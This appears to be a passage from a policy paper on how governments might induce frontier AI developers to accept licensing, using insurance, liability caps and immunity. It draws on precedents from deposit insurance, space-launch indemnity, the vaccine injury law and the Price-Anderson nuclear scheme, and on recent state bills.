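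A government with a weak threat might still reach an agreement by asking for less. Segerson and Miceli (1997) found in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* that a single polluter and a regulator can always reach an agreement that benefits both, but that how much pollution it removes depends on the probability of legislation. In the terms used here, a government that cannot raise B or q can lower K by shortening the review, narrowing the tests or giving up the power to refuse. The company might then sign, but the government would gain very little control.

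If a government negotiated a common licence with all AI developers at once, the developer most opposed to it could set the terms for everyone. Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, found that when a regulator negotiates with several firms, the firm with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control essentially determines the outcome.

### Who would refuse

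No frontier developer has yet had to decide on such an offer, so predictions about who would refuse are based on what each would gain and lose by accepting.

The developers that would lose the most from delay would need the largest inducements. The invented developer loses $500 million for each month of delay, while a smaller one might lose $50 million a month but have the same $200 million of compliance costs. With a 75% chance of compulsion, the larger developer needs an inducement worth $300 million and the smaller one needs $75 million. An offer worth $150 million to each would persuade only the smaller one, and the larger one probably has the more capable models. However, some inducements, such as protection from lawsuits, are worth more to a developer with more users and more money to lose.

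Developers that publish their model weights would have a different objection. Once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot recall it, limit who uses it or correct every copy, so a licence that required any of these would amount to a ban on publishing the weights. K would then include most of the value of that business model. Government help in protecting weights from theft would also be worth little to a company that gives them away. Such developers might accept a licence whose requirements ended with a test before release, because they could meet them while they still controlled the model.

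A foreign developer with few American customers has little to fear from an American law, so its q is low. Many of the benefits would also be useless to it, or the government would not want to give them. It is hard to imagine the government sharing American secrets with a foreign company in return for its accepting a licence. A foreign developer that depends on sales in the United States is in a weaker position, because Congress could make a licence a condition of those sales.

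An inducement can also attract the wrong companies. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats a regulation as a set of licences that companies can choose to take up, and looks for terms that give compliant companies a reason to take part while holding non-compliant ones to the requirement. These terms rely on companies responding rationally to expected gains and losses, and do not physically stop anyone from releasing a model. A flat payment for signing serves this aim poorly because it appeals most to companies that already meet the standard and to those that expect to take the money and evade the conditions. A benefit that depends on passing each test would avoid some of that waste.

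### Deposit insurance and the banks

American banks were private businesses long before the federal government offered to insure their deposits. In 1933, after years of bank failures, Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to repay depositors, up to a limit, if an insured bank failed. In exchange, banks paid premiums and accepted federal supervision. This is probably the closest precedent for an offer to AI developers, because the banks were already private and many of them could realistically have refused.

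They made that choice in unusual circumstances. According to the FDIC's history, about 4,000 banks suspended operations in 1933, and depositors lost $540 million, or 2.15% of all deposits in commercial banks. In March, President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country, and banks needed a licence to reopen. Bankers therefore knew that their customers might panic and that the government was willing to close their banks.

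Industry leaders opposed the insurance anyway. The president of the American Bankers Association called it "unsound, unscientific and dangerous", and the association urged its members to ask Roosevelt to veto the bill. He signed it in June 1933.

The law required banks in the Federal Reserve System to join the temporary insurance fund. State-chartered banks outside the system could choose to join if their state certified them as solvent and they passed an FDIC examination. Each insured bank owed 0.5% of its insurable deposits, half of it at once. In return, the fund covered each depositor for up to $2,500. The limit rose to $5,000 for most banks in July 1934.

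Almost 8,000 banks outside the Federal Reserve applied for deposit insurance in the last months of 1933. The FDIC approved about 6,500 of them (83%), rejected about 940 (12%), and was still considering about 300 when the insurance began on 1 January 1934. The insurance then covered 13,201 banks, including 90% of all commercial banks. Roughly 1,400 commercial banks were uninsured, not many more than the number rejected or still under consideration, which suggests that few commercial banks stayed out by choice.

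Mutual savings banks, which belonged to their depositors, were far less interested, and only 36% of them joined at the start. They could legally restrict withdrawals, so runs had not hurt them as badly. Many thought they were safer than commercial banks and should not pay the same premium. Some could not join because their states barred them from buying the FDIC stock that the planned permanent scheme required. Others disliked the New Deal.

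The gap widened in mid-1934, when the FDIC let banks outside the Federal Reserve leave. Only 21 commercial banks left, compared with 169 savings banks. As the participation condition predicts, the banks that most needed their depositors' confidence accepted supervision and stayed, while those that could manage without the insurance mostly left. State law and politics also played a part.

Insurance also made refusal less attractive over time. From 1934, insured banks had to display a sign saying they were insured, so that depositors would notice when a bank lacked one. Each bank that joined increased the pressure on those that had not. By the end of 1934, insured banks held 98% of the assets of all licensed commercial banks, and the American Bankers Association had endorsed the temporary plan.

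An AI licence might gain value in the same way if business customers or insurers came to insist on it. For that to happen, the licence would have to be evidence of something they cared about and could not easily check themselves. Customers of a large AI developer may need such evidence less than depositors who had just watched thousands of banks close, because they may already trust the company's name.

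In exchange, the government gained considerable control. FDIC's *The 1930's*, a timeline of the decade, records that the 1933 law extended federal oversight to all commercial banks for the first time. The FDIC found that 35% of the newly admitted state banks had too little capital, and by the end of 1934 its examinations and a rescue programme had cut this share to 13%. A 1935 law required insured banks outside the Federal Reserve to get the FDIC's approval before opening branches or reducing their capital. The FDIC could also end the insurance of a bank that kept up unsafe practices, which by then could have been a severe punishment.

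The government's original plan would have required every insured bank to join the Federal Reserve within two years. State banks objected, and Congress first postponed the requirement, then limited it to banks with more than $1 million in deposits, and finally dropped it in 1939.

The public cost was small at first. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve banks provided $289 million. The FDIC repaid the money by the end of 1948 and later paid them about $81 million to cover the interest they had lost. From 1934 to 1941, the FDIC handled 370 bank failures at a cost of nearly $23 million.

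The premium, however, assumed that the worst banking crises would not recur. The FDIC had calculated that covering the losses of 1865 to 1934 would have taken a yearly charge of about a third of 1% of deposits. By leaving out the worst crisis years, it arrived at a twelfth of 1%, which Congress adopted in 1935. The FDIC acknowledges that a later banking crisis, the worst since the early 1930s, left the insurance fund insolvent. Anyone pricing an indemnity for AI accidents would also be tempted to leave out rare disasters, and would have no record of past losses to correct the estimate.

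### Space launch

Private companies that launch rockets from the United States receive a government indemnity along with their licence. The licence was already compulsory when the government added the indemnity, so these companies did not accept licensing in exchange for it, as AI developers might.

Before there was a launch licence, companies that wanted to launch rockets had to satisfy many authorities at once. Space Services dealt with 18 federal agencies and 22 statutes for a test launch from Texas in 1982, according to the FAA. In 1984 Congress gave the Department of Transportation the job of licensing commercial launches, and the FAA took it over in 1995. A single licence could reduce the burden of regulation for these companies. An AI developer that now needs no federal permission would not get that benefit, though one facing many conflicting state rules might get something similar.

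The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) explains that a company needs a licence to launch a rocket from the United States, and that American citizens need one even to launch from abroad. An American company therefore can't avoid licensing by moving overseas, so in the participation condition q is 1 and the inducement can be zero.

Congress added the indemnity four years later for another reason, which was that foreign governments were offering similar or better protection to their own launch companies. Its *Commercial Space Launch Act Amendments of 1988* (1988) declared that the American industry had to be competitive internationally. In a study that the FAA sent to Congress in 2002, the industry's advisory committee described competitiveness as the main aim of the new liability rules.

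The 1988 law divides the cost of an accident into three layers. The company first buys insurance for the largest loss that the regulator thinks reasonably likely, up to $500 million, or less if insurers do not offer that much at a reasonable price. The government may pay claims from the public above that amount, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. The company is responsible for anything beyond that. The government does not pay for harm caused by the company's wilful misconduct.

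*Commercial Space Launches* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the required insurance averaged about $99 million a launch. Premiums were about 1% of that coverage or less, so a typical company paid roughly $1 million. The government's layer of coverage had grown with inflation to about $2.7 billion, and the GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) put it at $3.1 billion for 2017.

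Launch companies could replace part of the indemnity with private insurance fairly cheaply. Insurers told GAO they would generally cover up to $500 million a launch. At the same 1% rate, the extra $400 million would cost a typical company about $4 million. The cover above $500 million is harder to value. Insurers said they would have to charge more for it than launch companies could probably afford. Launch companies told GAO that losing the indemnity would raise their prices, but GAO could not say whether customers would go abroad as a result.

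A trade group's president told Congress in 2024 that companies spent millions of dollars on licensing for each mission, and complained of long delays. He had an interest in making the burden sound heavy, but his figure suggests that the licence can cost about as much as the indemnity is worth.

The government's promise is also uncertain, because Congress must approve the money after an accident before the government owes anything, and the 1988 indemnity was due to expire after five years. The industry told the FAA that both features put it at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. Congress has repeatedly extended the indemnity, often for only a year, according to Resources' *Space Launch Risk Redux*. SpaceNews reported a longer extension, from September 2025 to September 2028.

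A company will value a promise less if it doubts the promise will be kept. In the worked example, a developer that needs $300 million of value but sees only an even chance that Congress will honour the offer would want a promise of $600 million. If Congress could later withdraw the benefit but keep the licence in force, the developer would have even more reason to insist on an immediate benefit.

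So far, taxpayers have paid no claims under the indemnity. As of 2012, no launch accident anywhere had led to claims large enough to reach the portion a government would cover. The FAA counts more than 1,170 licensed or permitted launches and reentries by 31 operators as of June 2026, with no injuries to the public. Licensing is probably part of the reason, but so is geography, since orbital rockets mostly fly over the ocean.

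The indemnity's effect on the industry is harder to see. Licensed American launches fell from 17 in 1998 to none in 2011. The industry then recovered, and American companies made 154 launches in 2024, nearly 60% of the world's total. The indemnity was in force throughout, so it cannot by itself explain either the decline or the recovery. It may have removed one obstacle for companies that had other reasons to launch.

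### The 1986 vaccine law

Vaccine makers in the 1980s were already private and licensed, and the danger for the government was that they would stop making vaccines. Before 1986, courts could hold them strictly liable, so they might have to pay for an injury even if they had not been careless. The legal study *The National Childhood Vaccine Act* reports that industry officials, legal commentators and policymakers blamed this for rising prices, abandoned products and less innovation. By the end of 1985, only one company still made pertussis (whooping cough) vaccine in the United States, according to NDSU's *The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (NVICP) and Vaccine Manufacturer Liability* (2025).

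Congress responded in 1986 with a federal compensation programme, which opened in 1988. People injured by a covered vaccine could claim from a public fund, financed by a tax on vaccines, without proving that the maker was at fault. The makers received broad protection from lawsuits as long as they followed the rules for their products. Gigafact's *Are vaccine manufacturers in the US legally liable for side effects* (2020) describes how the Supreme Court interpreted that protection more widely in 2011.

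A maker in this position has to decide whether the business is still worth keeping. In another invented example, a maker that earned $10 million a year from a vaccine and expected to lose $15 million a year to lawsuits would leave the market unless somebody took on at least $5 million of those losses. The government was paying for continued supply and did not need to buy the makers' consent to a licence.

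The law appears to have done much of what Congress intended for vaccine makers. *Response to Vaccine Immunity* (2020), a chapter published by the Environmental Law Institute, concludes that it reduced their legal exposure. The effect on injured people is more mixed. BIO (2025), the biotechnology industry's trade association, says that those who are paid receive $405,000 on average, and argues that going to court would be harder and slower. But officials decide which injuries qualify. In 1995 they narrowed the definition of one kind of brain injury, and at least one family lost its claim as a result.

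An AI developer could argue, as vaccine makers did, that without protection it will withdraw a product the country needs. The argument was persuasive in 1986 because several companies had already left the market and parents had no other source of the vaccine. A government can check whether AI developers have already left the market and whether their users have alternatives before it grants protection.

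## Capped liability with insurance and public indemnity

If an AI model helped cause a catastrophe, its developer could owe more in damages than it could pay or any insurer would cover. A liability cap would limit by law how much it owed. In exchange, the government could require a licence, insurance and a contribution to the cost of other companies' accidents. The usual precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

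Such a scheme pays victims in layers. The company's own insurer pays first. If the damage exceeds the policy's limit, every licensed company pays into a pool, up to a fixed amount each. Liability is capped at the total of the policy limit and the pool. Taxpayers cover any damage above that, or victims bear it themselves.

In a hypothetical scheme with six licensed AI developers, each carries $2 billion of insurance and owes up to $3 billion after an accident at any of the six. Those contributions total up to $18 billion, and the insurance of the developer that had the accident brings the cap to $20 billion. If the accident did $1 trillion of damage, taxpayers or victims would bear the other $980 billion.

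### From public money to an industry pool

At first the second layer was $500 million of public money on top of $60 million of private insurance. Congress began replacing this indemnity in 1975 by requiring reactor owners to contribute up to $5 million per reactor after an accident. The government's share shrank as more reactors opened. By late 1982 there were 80, whose owners would together contribute up to $400 million. With $160 million of private insurance, the industry could now cover the whole $560 million.

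That total had not risen in 25 years, despite inflation. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put it at about $660 million. In 1988 Congress raised it to roughly $7 billion.

Each nuclear site now carries $500 million of private insurance, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, and each of 95 reactors can be charged up to about $158 million for a shared pool. A 5% surcharge on the pool payments can bring the total to about $16.3 billion. The private policy cost the owner of a single-reactor site an average of $1.1 million in 2025. Owners pay into the pool only after an accident. Each reactor then owes at most $24.7 million a year, the Congressional Research Service notes, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The annual limit spares owners a sudden large bill but could delay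 compensation for victims.

In 2024, Congress set the scheme to expire in 2065, but the expiry applies only to new reactors. Reactors already in the scheme stay covered for as long as they operate.

Public money still supports parts of the industry. Reactors under 100 megawatts do not join the pool. Their liability is capped at $560 million, and the government pays whatever part of that their insurance does not cover. The government also indemnifies the contractors that run its own nuclear sites for their entire liability, which is now capped at $16.6 billion. Congress made that indemnity mandatory in 1988, and the Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) records that the same law introduced fines for indemnified contractors that break safety rules. A government that indemnified AI developers could likewise use penalties to replace some of the pressure that lawsuits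 would otherwise apply.

No American accident has been large enough to draw on the pool. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which led to more claims than any other, cost insurers about $71 million, well within the $140 million of private cover then available. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion. Congress would decide whether to pay for damage above that cap, and the law does not provide a source of funding for it.

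### A version for AI

Cristian Trout, who now works for an AI insurance company, has adapted the nuclear scheme to AI in a series of papers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) would apply special rules only to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would have strict, exclusive and limited liability for these events, and insurance would be compulsory.

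Under strict liability, a developer would be liable even if it had been as careful as its competitors, so it would have a reason to find better precautions than the industry norm. Trout thinks developers can usually reduce the risk more cheaply than their customers can, especially as AI systems act with less supervision.

Under exclusive liability, victims could claim only against the developer. This concentrates the pressure on one company, and insurers do not have to set money aside for the same accident under several companies' policies. Price-Anderson achieves a similar result differently. The Department of Energy explains that state law still decides who is liable, but the scheme also protects suppliers and others who share the blame. One weakness of exclusive liability is that customers have less reason to avoid using a model recklessly.

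The cap is meant to make the risk insurable at an affordable price. Trout argues that it need not make developers less careful, because bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. He suggests that raising a cap far above $200 billion would mainly lead developers to do less, without making them more careful.

Compulsory insurance ensures some money for victims. It also addresses the winner's curse, in which the developers that race ahead may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. A yearly premium turns a distant and uncertain loss into a bill they must pay now. Insurers with money at stake also have reason to inspect. American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the private layer of nuclear cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge for the riskier ones.

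A later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), recommends a narrower mandate. A few leading developers would each carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including some that ordinary policies exclude, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. They could not use captives (insurers that they own and that cover only them), because a captive has little reason to challenge its parent.

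Trout would prefer the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Reactor owners have one, and its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants. When one utility didn't heed the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the regulator, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive and chief operating officer. If AI developers refused to cooperate, the government could threaten to make insurers form a joint pool, which would probably charge more. Trout's employer could gain from such a mandate, though it did not fund the paper.

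*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a government indemnity for losses too large for any insurer, with a risk-based fee on each training run. The government's nuclear indemnity fee, by contrast, depended only on a reactor's power output, so a careful operator paid as much as a careless one with a plant of the same size.

Officials would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. They would pay more for answers that proved more common than the respondents had predicted. In theory, each respondent would then earn the most by answering honestly, provided that most of the others did too. A developer would still have a motive to understate the risk, so officials could ignore its answers when they set its own fee. Trout accepts that the survey method needs more testing. Under the proposal, some of the fees would fund safety research.

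### What a cap gives away

Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. If the developer is worth $100 billion, it can lose no more than that, because bankruptcy wipes out the rest of the debt. Its share of the expected loss is therefore only $100 million a year. A $20 billion liability cap would cut its share to $20 million.

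The table compares these cases with the pool of six developers described above and with a fee for the layer beyond the cap. All the numbers are invented and rest on three assumptions: victims win every claim, premiums match expected payouts, and all six developers are equally risky.

| Rule | Developer's expected cost per year | What it saves by halving its own risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for all the harm | $1 billion | $500 million |
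| No cap, but bankruptcy at $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| $20 billion cap, paid by the developer alone | $20 million | $10 million |
| $20 billion cap, with the pool of six | $20 million | $2.5 million |
| $20 billion cap and a risk-based fee | $1 billion | $500 million |

The cap is worth $80 million a year to this developer, much less than the $980 million of expected harm above the cap, because bankruptcy would already have spared the developer from paying for $900 million of that harm.

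The cap also creates moral hazard, because it gives the developer less reason to be careful. Suppose a safety measure costs $30 million a year and halves the risk. Without a cap, the measure saves the developer $50 million, so it is worth buying. With the cap, it saves only $10 million, and a developer that considered only its own costs would skip it. Everyone else would then bear an extra $490 million a year of expected harm.

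Leaving liability uncapped solves only part of the problem. If the same measure cost $200 million a year, it would still be a bargain for society, but a company protected by bankruptcy would not buy it. A risk-based fee would make the measure worth buying. If the government charged $980 million a year to cover the layer above the cap, and halved the charge if the risk halved, the measure would save the developer $500 million.

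The fee is appropriate only if the risk estimate is accurate. If officials put the chance at 1 in 10,000, the fee falls to $98 million, but at 1 in 100 it rises to $9.8 billion, which few companies would agree to pay. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to dispute the estimate.

Private insurers could restore some of the care that developers lose under a cap, but they also pay nothing for damage above it. An insurer covering the full $20 billion would save only $10 million a year if the risk were halved. Its inspections might still be worth much more to the public, since many precautions against a $20 billion accident would also help prevent a $1 trillion one. An insurer can also refuse cover, which would stop the developer from operating if insurance were compulsory.

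A pool weakens each developer's incentive to prevent its own accident, because its rivals would pay most of the cost. In the example, a developer that has an accident pays only $5 billion of the $20 billion, through its insurance and its share of the pool. Accidents at the other five developers also cost it an expected $15 million a year. This gives it a reason to watch them, as reactor owners watch one another, but AI developers compete more directly and may be reluctant to let rivals inspect their work.

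A cap can improve on unlimited liability if developers must carry insurance up to the cap. A $200 billion cap would not protect the $100 billion developer. But if the law made it buy the full $200 billion of cover at a fair price, it would pay $200 million a year, twice the annual cost it faces without a cap. The obstacle is the supply of insurance, as Trout could find no company with more than about $20 billion of cover in total.

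A $20 billion cap is worth far more to a richer developer. A company worth over $1 trillion could in principle pay for all the harm in the example, so the cap would save it $980 million a year. In a 2025 paper, Trout put the market values of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the low trillions and considered it extremely unlikely that any of them would be unable to pay a $20 billion claim. However, victims could not count on collecting close to a company's full market value, because its share price would probably collapse after a catastrophe.

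### What the nuclear cap has been worth

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated how much reactor owners gain from their liability cap. They fitted a probability distribution of accident losses using the premiums owners paid for the first $160 million of cover and the regulator's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. From this they estimated that expected losses above the cap were $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and $22 million after the 1988 amendments raised the cap.

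Eight years later, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) replied in the same journal that the calculation was based on a misreading of the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. That would reduce the $22 million to between $2.2 million and $5.5 million. The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) put the effect at less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

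Anthony Heyes had by then rejected the whole method, including his own correction to it. He wrote in *Regulation* (2002) that it assumes insurers know the true odds of a disaster and set the premium accordingly. He thought they didn't know the odds either, and called the situation "symmetric ignorance". He guessed that the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

For a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time, that is about $40 million to $2.4 billion a year. Even the low end is higher than Dubin and Rothwell's $22 million, and the high end is more than the electricity would normally sell for. The estimates vary so much because most of the subsidy comes from accidents that have never happened in the United States, and a small change in their assumed odds changes the result a lot. An analyst valuing a cap for AI developers would have even less data, since there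 is no established market in AI catastrophe insurance from which to take premiums.

Heyes was more confident that a cap weakens an operator's incentive to prevent the worst accidents. He accepted that an accident would still badly damage the operator's own plant and reputation. But under a cap, the regulator has to make up for the weaker incentive, and he doubted that regulators could. A government that capped AI developers' liability would similarly depend more on its licence conditions to prevent accidents, so it should not offer the cap in exchange for a weak licence.

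### Can insurers price an AI catastrophe?

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies classic insurability criteria to AI, including insurers' preference for random losses, a known maximum loss and a premium that both sides can accept. A liability cap sets the insurer's maximum loss, but the insurer must still estimate how likely a claim is.

Past losses are a poor guide to future ones because AI is developing so quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months, so an insurer's records soon describe systems that nobody uses any more. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. A fault in one model could therefore produce claims from thousands of customers at once, whereas insurers usually rely on only a few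 customers having large losses in the same year.

It may also be hard to agree on what the policy covers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over the definition of an insurable AI incident. Instruments can detect a release of radiation, but if criminals used a model's advice in an attack, lawyers could argue for years about how much the advice had mattered. The developer might even want the court to find that its model caused a catastrophe, if that brought the claims under the cap.

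The record of insurers with other rare disasters is mixed. According to Trout, a 1981 study used nuclear premiums to infer that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation. The government estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. This is some evidence against Heyes's view that nobody in the industry knew anything useful, but it concerns how often reactors suffer damage and is little help in estimating the cost of the worst accidents.

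Terrorism insurance went much worse. Before September 2001, insurers usually included it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers handle dangers they have thought about reasonably well, even uncertain ones, but do badly with those they haven't considered. Researchers have already described many possible AI disasters, which helps, but insurers would need much more than these descriptions to set a price.

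Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of AI catastrophe risk for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues are more hopeful about insuring AI agents in ordinary business use, where they think limits in the billions are achievable by 2030. They too expect the most extreme risks to require a developers' mutual, bonds that pass the loss to investors, or government support. Private cover may not grow much as insurers gain experience, since the largest nuclear policy is little bigger, after inflation, than it was in 1957.

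### Would developers trade for it?

At those prices, the developer in the example would turn the offer down. If the same rates applied to $2 billion of insurance, it would pay $120 million to $200 million a year in premiums, while the cap would save it $80 million. It would also bear the cost of the licence. A mutual might be cheaper. The government could also pay part of the premium, but it would then be offering a subsidy as well as a cap.

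*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic. It argues that Price-Anderson shows how a cap can persuade companies to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily, and that AI companies might accept certification for the same reason. The precedent is weaker than the paper suggests, because the nuclear cap helped draw companies into a new industry, while AI developers are already in business.

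The people who run AI companies may also not worry much about claims for damages. Trout once treated bankruptcy as the main reason developers might take too little care, but he now puts more weight on the race for market share and founders' overconfidence. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. If he is right, they would not give up much to avoid a $20 billion claim.

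Developers' customers may care more about liability protection than developers do. In surveys cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors, and more than 90% wanted insurance designed for AI. Exclusive liability would protect those customers from lawsuits after a catastrophe. A developer might value the extra sales more than its own protection, although most errors that worry businesses are probably far too small for a catastrophe scheme to cover.

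### The case for unlimited liability

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wants to increase developers' liability. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill, published in July, that would make frontier developers strictly liable for all the catastrophic harm their models cause. The bill counts harm as catastrophic if, in one event or over 12 months, it includes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

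The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. Like Trout's scheme, it makes developers responsible and exempts their customers. It would also cancel contracts that require smaller companies to pay a developer's damages. A developer that published its model weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable harm from any version others made.

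The institute compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which are dangerous even when done carefully and are already subject to strict liability. The institute adds that victims of an AI catastrophe could hardly prove carelessness, because the company holds the evidence about how its model was designed and trained. On this view, a cap would remove pressure from the few companies that can make the models safer.

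The worked example supports the institute's argument against a cap without a fee. Under unlimited liability, the $100 billion developer faces an expected loss of $100 million a year, five times as much as under the cap, and the gap is far wider for a richer company. But a cap with a well-set fee would make the developer face the full $1 billion. The choice therefore depends partly on whether Congress would set such a fee and keep it despite industry pressure. The nuclear precedent is discouraging because the government charged by reactor size and never by risk.

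Unlimited liability also does not by itself ensure that victims are paid. The bill would let them recover the full amount from any developer that helped build the model, which is useful if one developer is bankrupt and another is not. Compulsory insurance would pay victims a smaller sum more reliably.

A government could combine the two approaches by making all frontier developers strictly liable and capping liability only for those that accept a licence. Suppose victims of the $1 trillion accident would have an even chance of winning in court under present law. The $100 billion developer would then face an expected loss of $50 million a year, and moving to strict liability with a $20 billion cap would save it only $30 million a year. If the developer would otherwise be strictly liable under the institute's bill, the same cap would save it $80 million a year.

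## Immunity from lawsuits for developers who submit to review

An indemnity and an immunity can be worth the same to a developer, but different people bear the loss. Suppose an AI model does $100 million of harm and the victims would win in court. Either protection would save the developer $100 million. Under an indemnity, the government would pay the victims that amount, while under an immunity neither the developer nor the government would pay them anything.

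Immunity is an easy inducement for a government to offer because it doesn't appear in the budget. The cost falls on whoever is injured. A safe harbour is conditional immunity, so its value to the public depends on what a developer must do to qualify.

The strength of the protection also varies. Full immunity defeats a claim even if the victim proves the developer was careless. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes the developer took proper care unless the victim shows otherwise. In the weakest version, a successful audit is just one piece of evidence for the court to weigh.

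### Immunity for publishing documents

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act (*S. 2081*) in the U.S. Senate in June 2025 to protect AI developers from lawsuits when professionals use their products at work. Under the bill, a patient could not sue a qualifying developer over an AI error that misled a doctor, but could still sue the doctor.

To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before releasing its product. The model card describes the training data, tests, intended uses and limitations, and the model specification sets out the instructions that steer the product's behaviour. The developer could black out only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. It would also have to warn professionals about known ways the product fails.

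The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. If it missed the deadline, it would lose its immunity for any later harm that the delay caused. The bill's immunity doesn't cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or use outside professional work.

A court would examine the documents only after somebody sued, and no official would check them beforehand. The court would judge the model card partly by whether it was as rigorous as those of other companies, so the standard would fall if the whole industry published less. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, but Congress had not enacted it by its proposed start date of 1 December 2025.

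An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), offered protection against much larger claims. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more than $100 million of compute. It would have barred claims against their developers for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

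A developer would have qualified by publishing a safety protocol, following it before releasing a model, and publishing a report on its tests at release. It would have lost the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill listed the topics a protocol must cover but set no minimum level of safety, so a developer could have qualified by following a lax protocol it wrote itself. The bill also did not clearly require the developer to keep following the protocol after release.

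A developer with a similar protocol could instead have agreed to follow the European Union's safety requirements or to let a US federal agency test its models. Federal testing would have given officials access to the models but no power to stop a release.

Oddly, the damage threshold would have let victims' families sue the developer if criminals used a model to make a weapon that killed 99 people and did little other damage, but not if the weapon killed 100. The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses almost the same threshold for the opposite purpose, to make developers strictly liable. California has also taken a different approach to autonomous systems. Its AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because the AI acted autonomously, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explains.

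OpenAI supported SB 3444. A spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Anthropic opposed the bill, and one of its lobbyists called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, also quotes two law professors critical of the bill. Anat Lior said intent would be very hard to prove, and that the law typically ignores the defendant's state of mind for highly dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil said developers would get near-total protection from claims over extreme events in return for a very weak requirement.

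The bill never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May.

That spring the legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). OpenAI, at least, did not make its support for audits depend on the immunity in SB 3444. But the audits check whether a developer complies with the law and cannot block a model, so OpenAI might want more in return for accepting a licence.

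### Immunity for a certificate

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let developers volunteer their AI models for outside review. McNerney's office presented legal protection as the reward for developers that met the standards. The state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify models, and each would have followed its own plan for testing models, monitoring them after release and withdrawing certificates.

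The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis of the first version, called the protection "near total". If a model had a certificate when it injured somebody, the victim could recover damages only for intentional misconduct. The protection also covered companies that used the model. In the committee's example, a company puts self-driving cars on the road despite noticing serious safety problems in their certified software, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not hold either the company or the software's developer liable.

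The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed even this generous version. The Chamber called terms such as "heightened care" vague, and both groups objected that industry had no role in the certifying organisations. They represent many companies besides frontier developers, but their opposition suggests that immunity may not win industry support if companies dislike the conditions.

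McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. Companies that merely used the model lost their protection. The bill stalled in 2025, and legislators later rewrote it.

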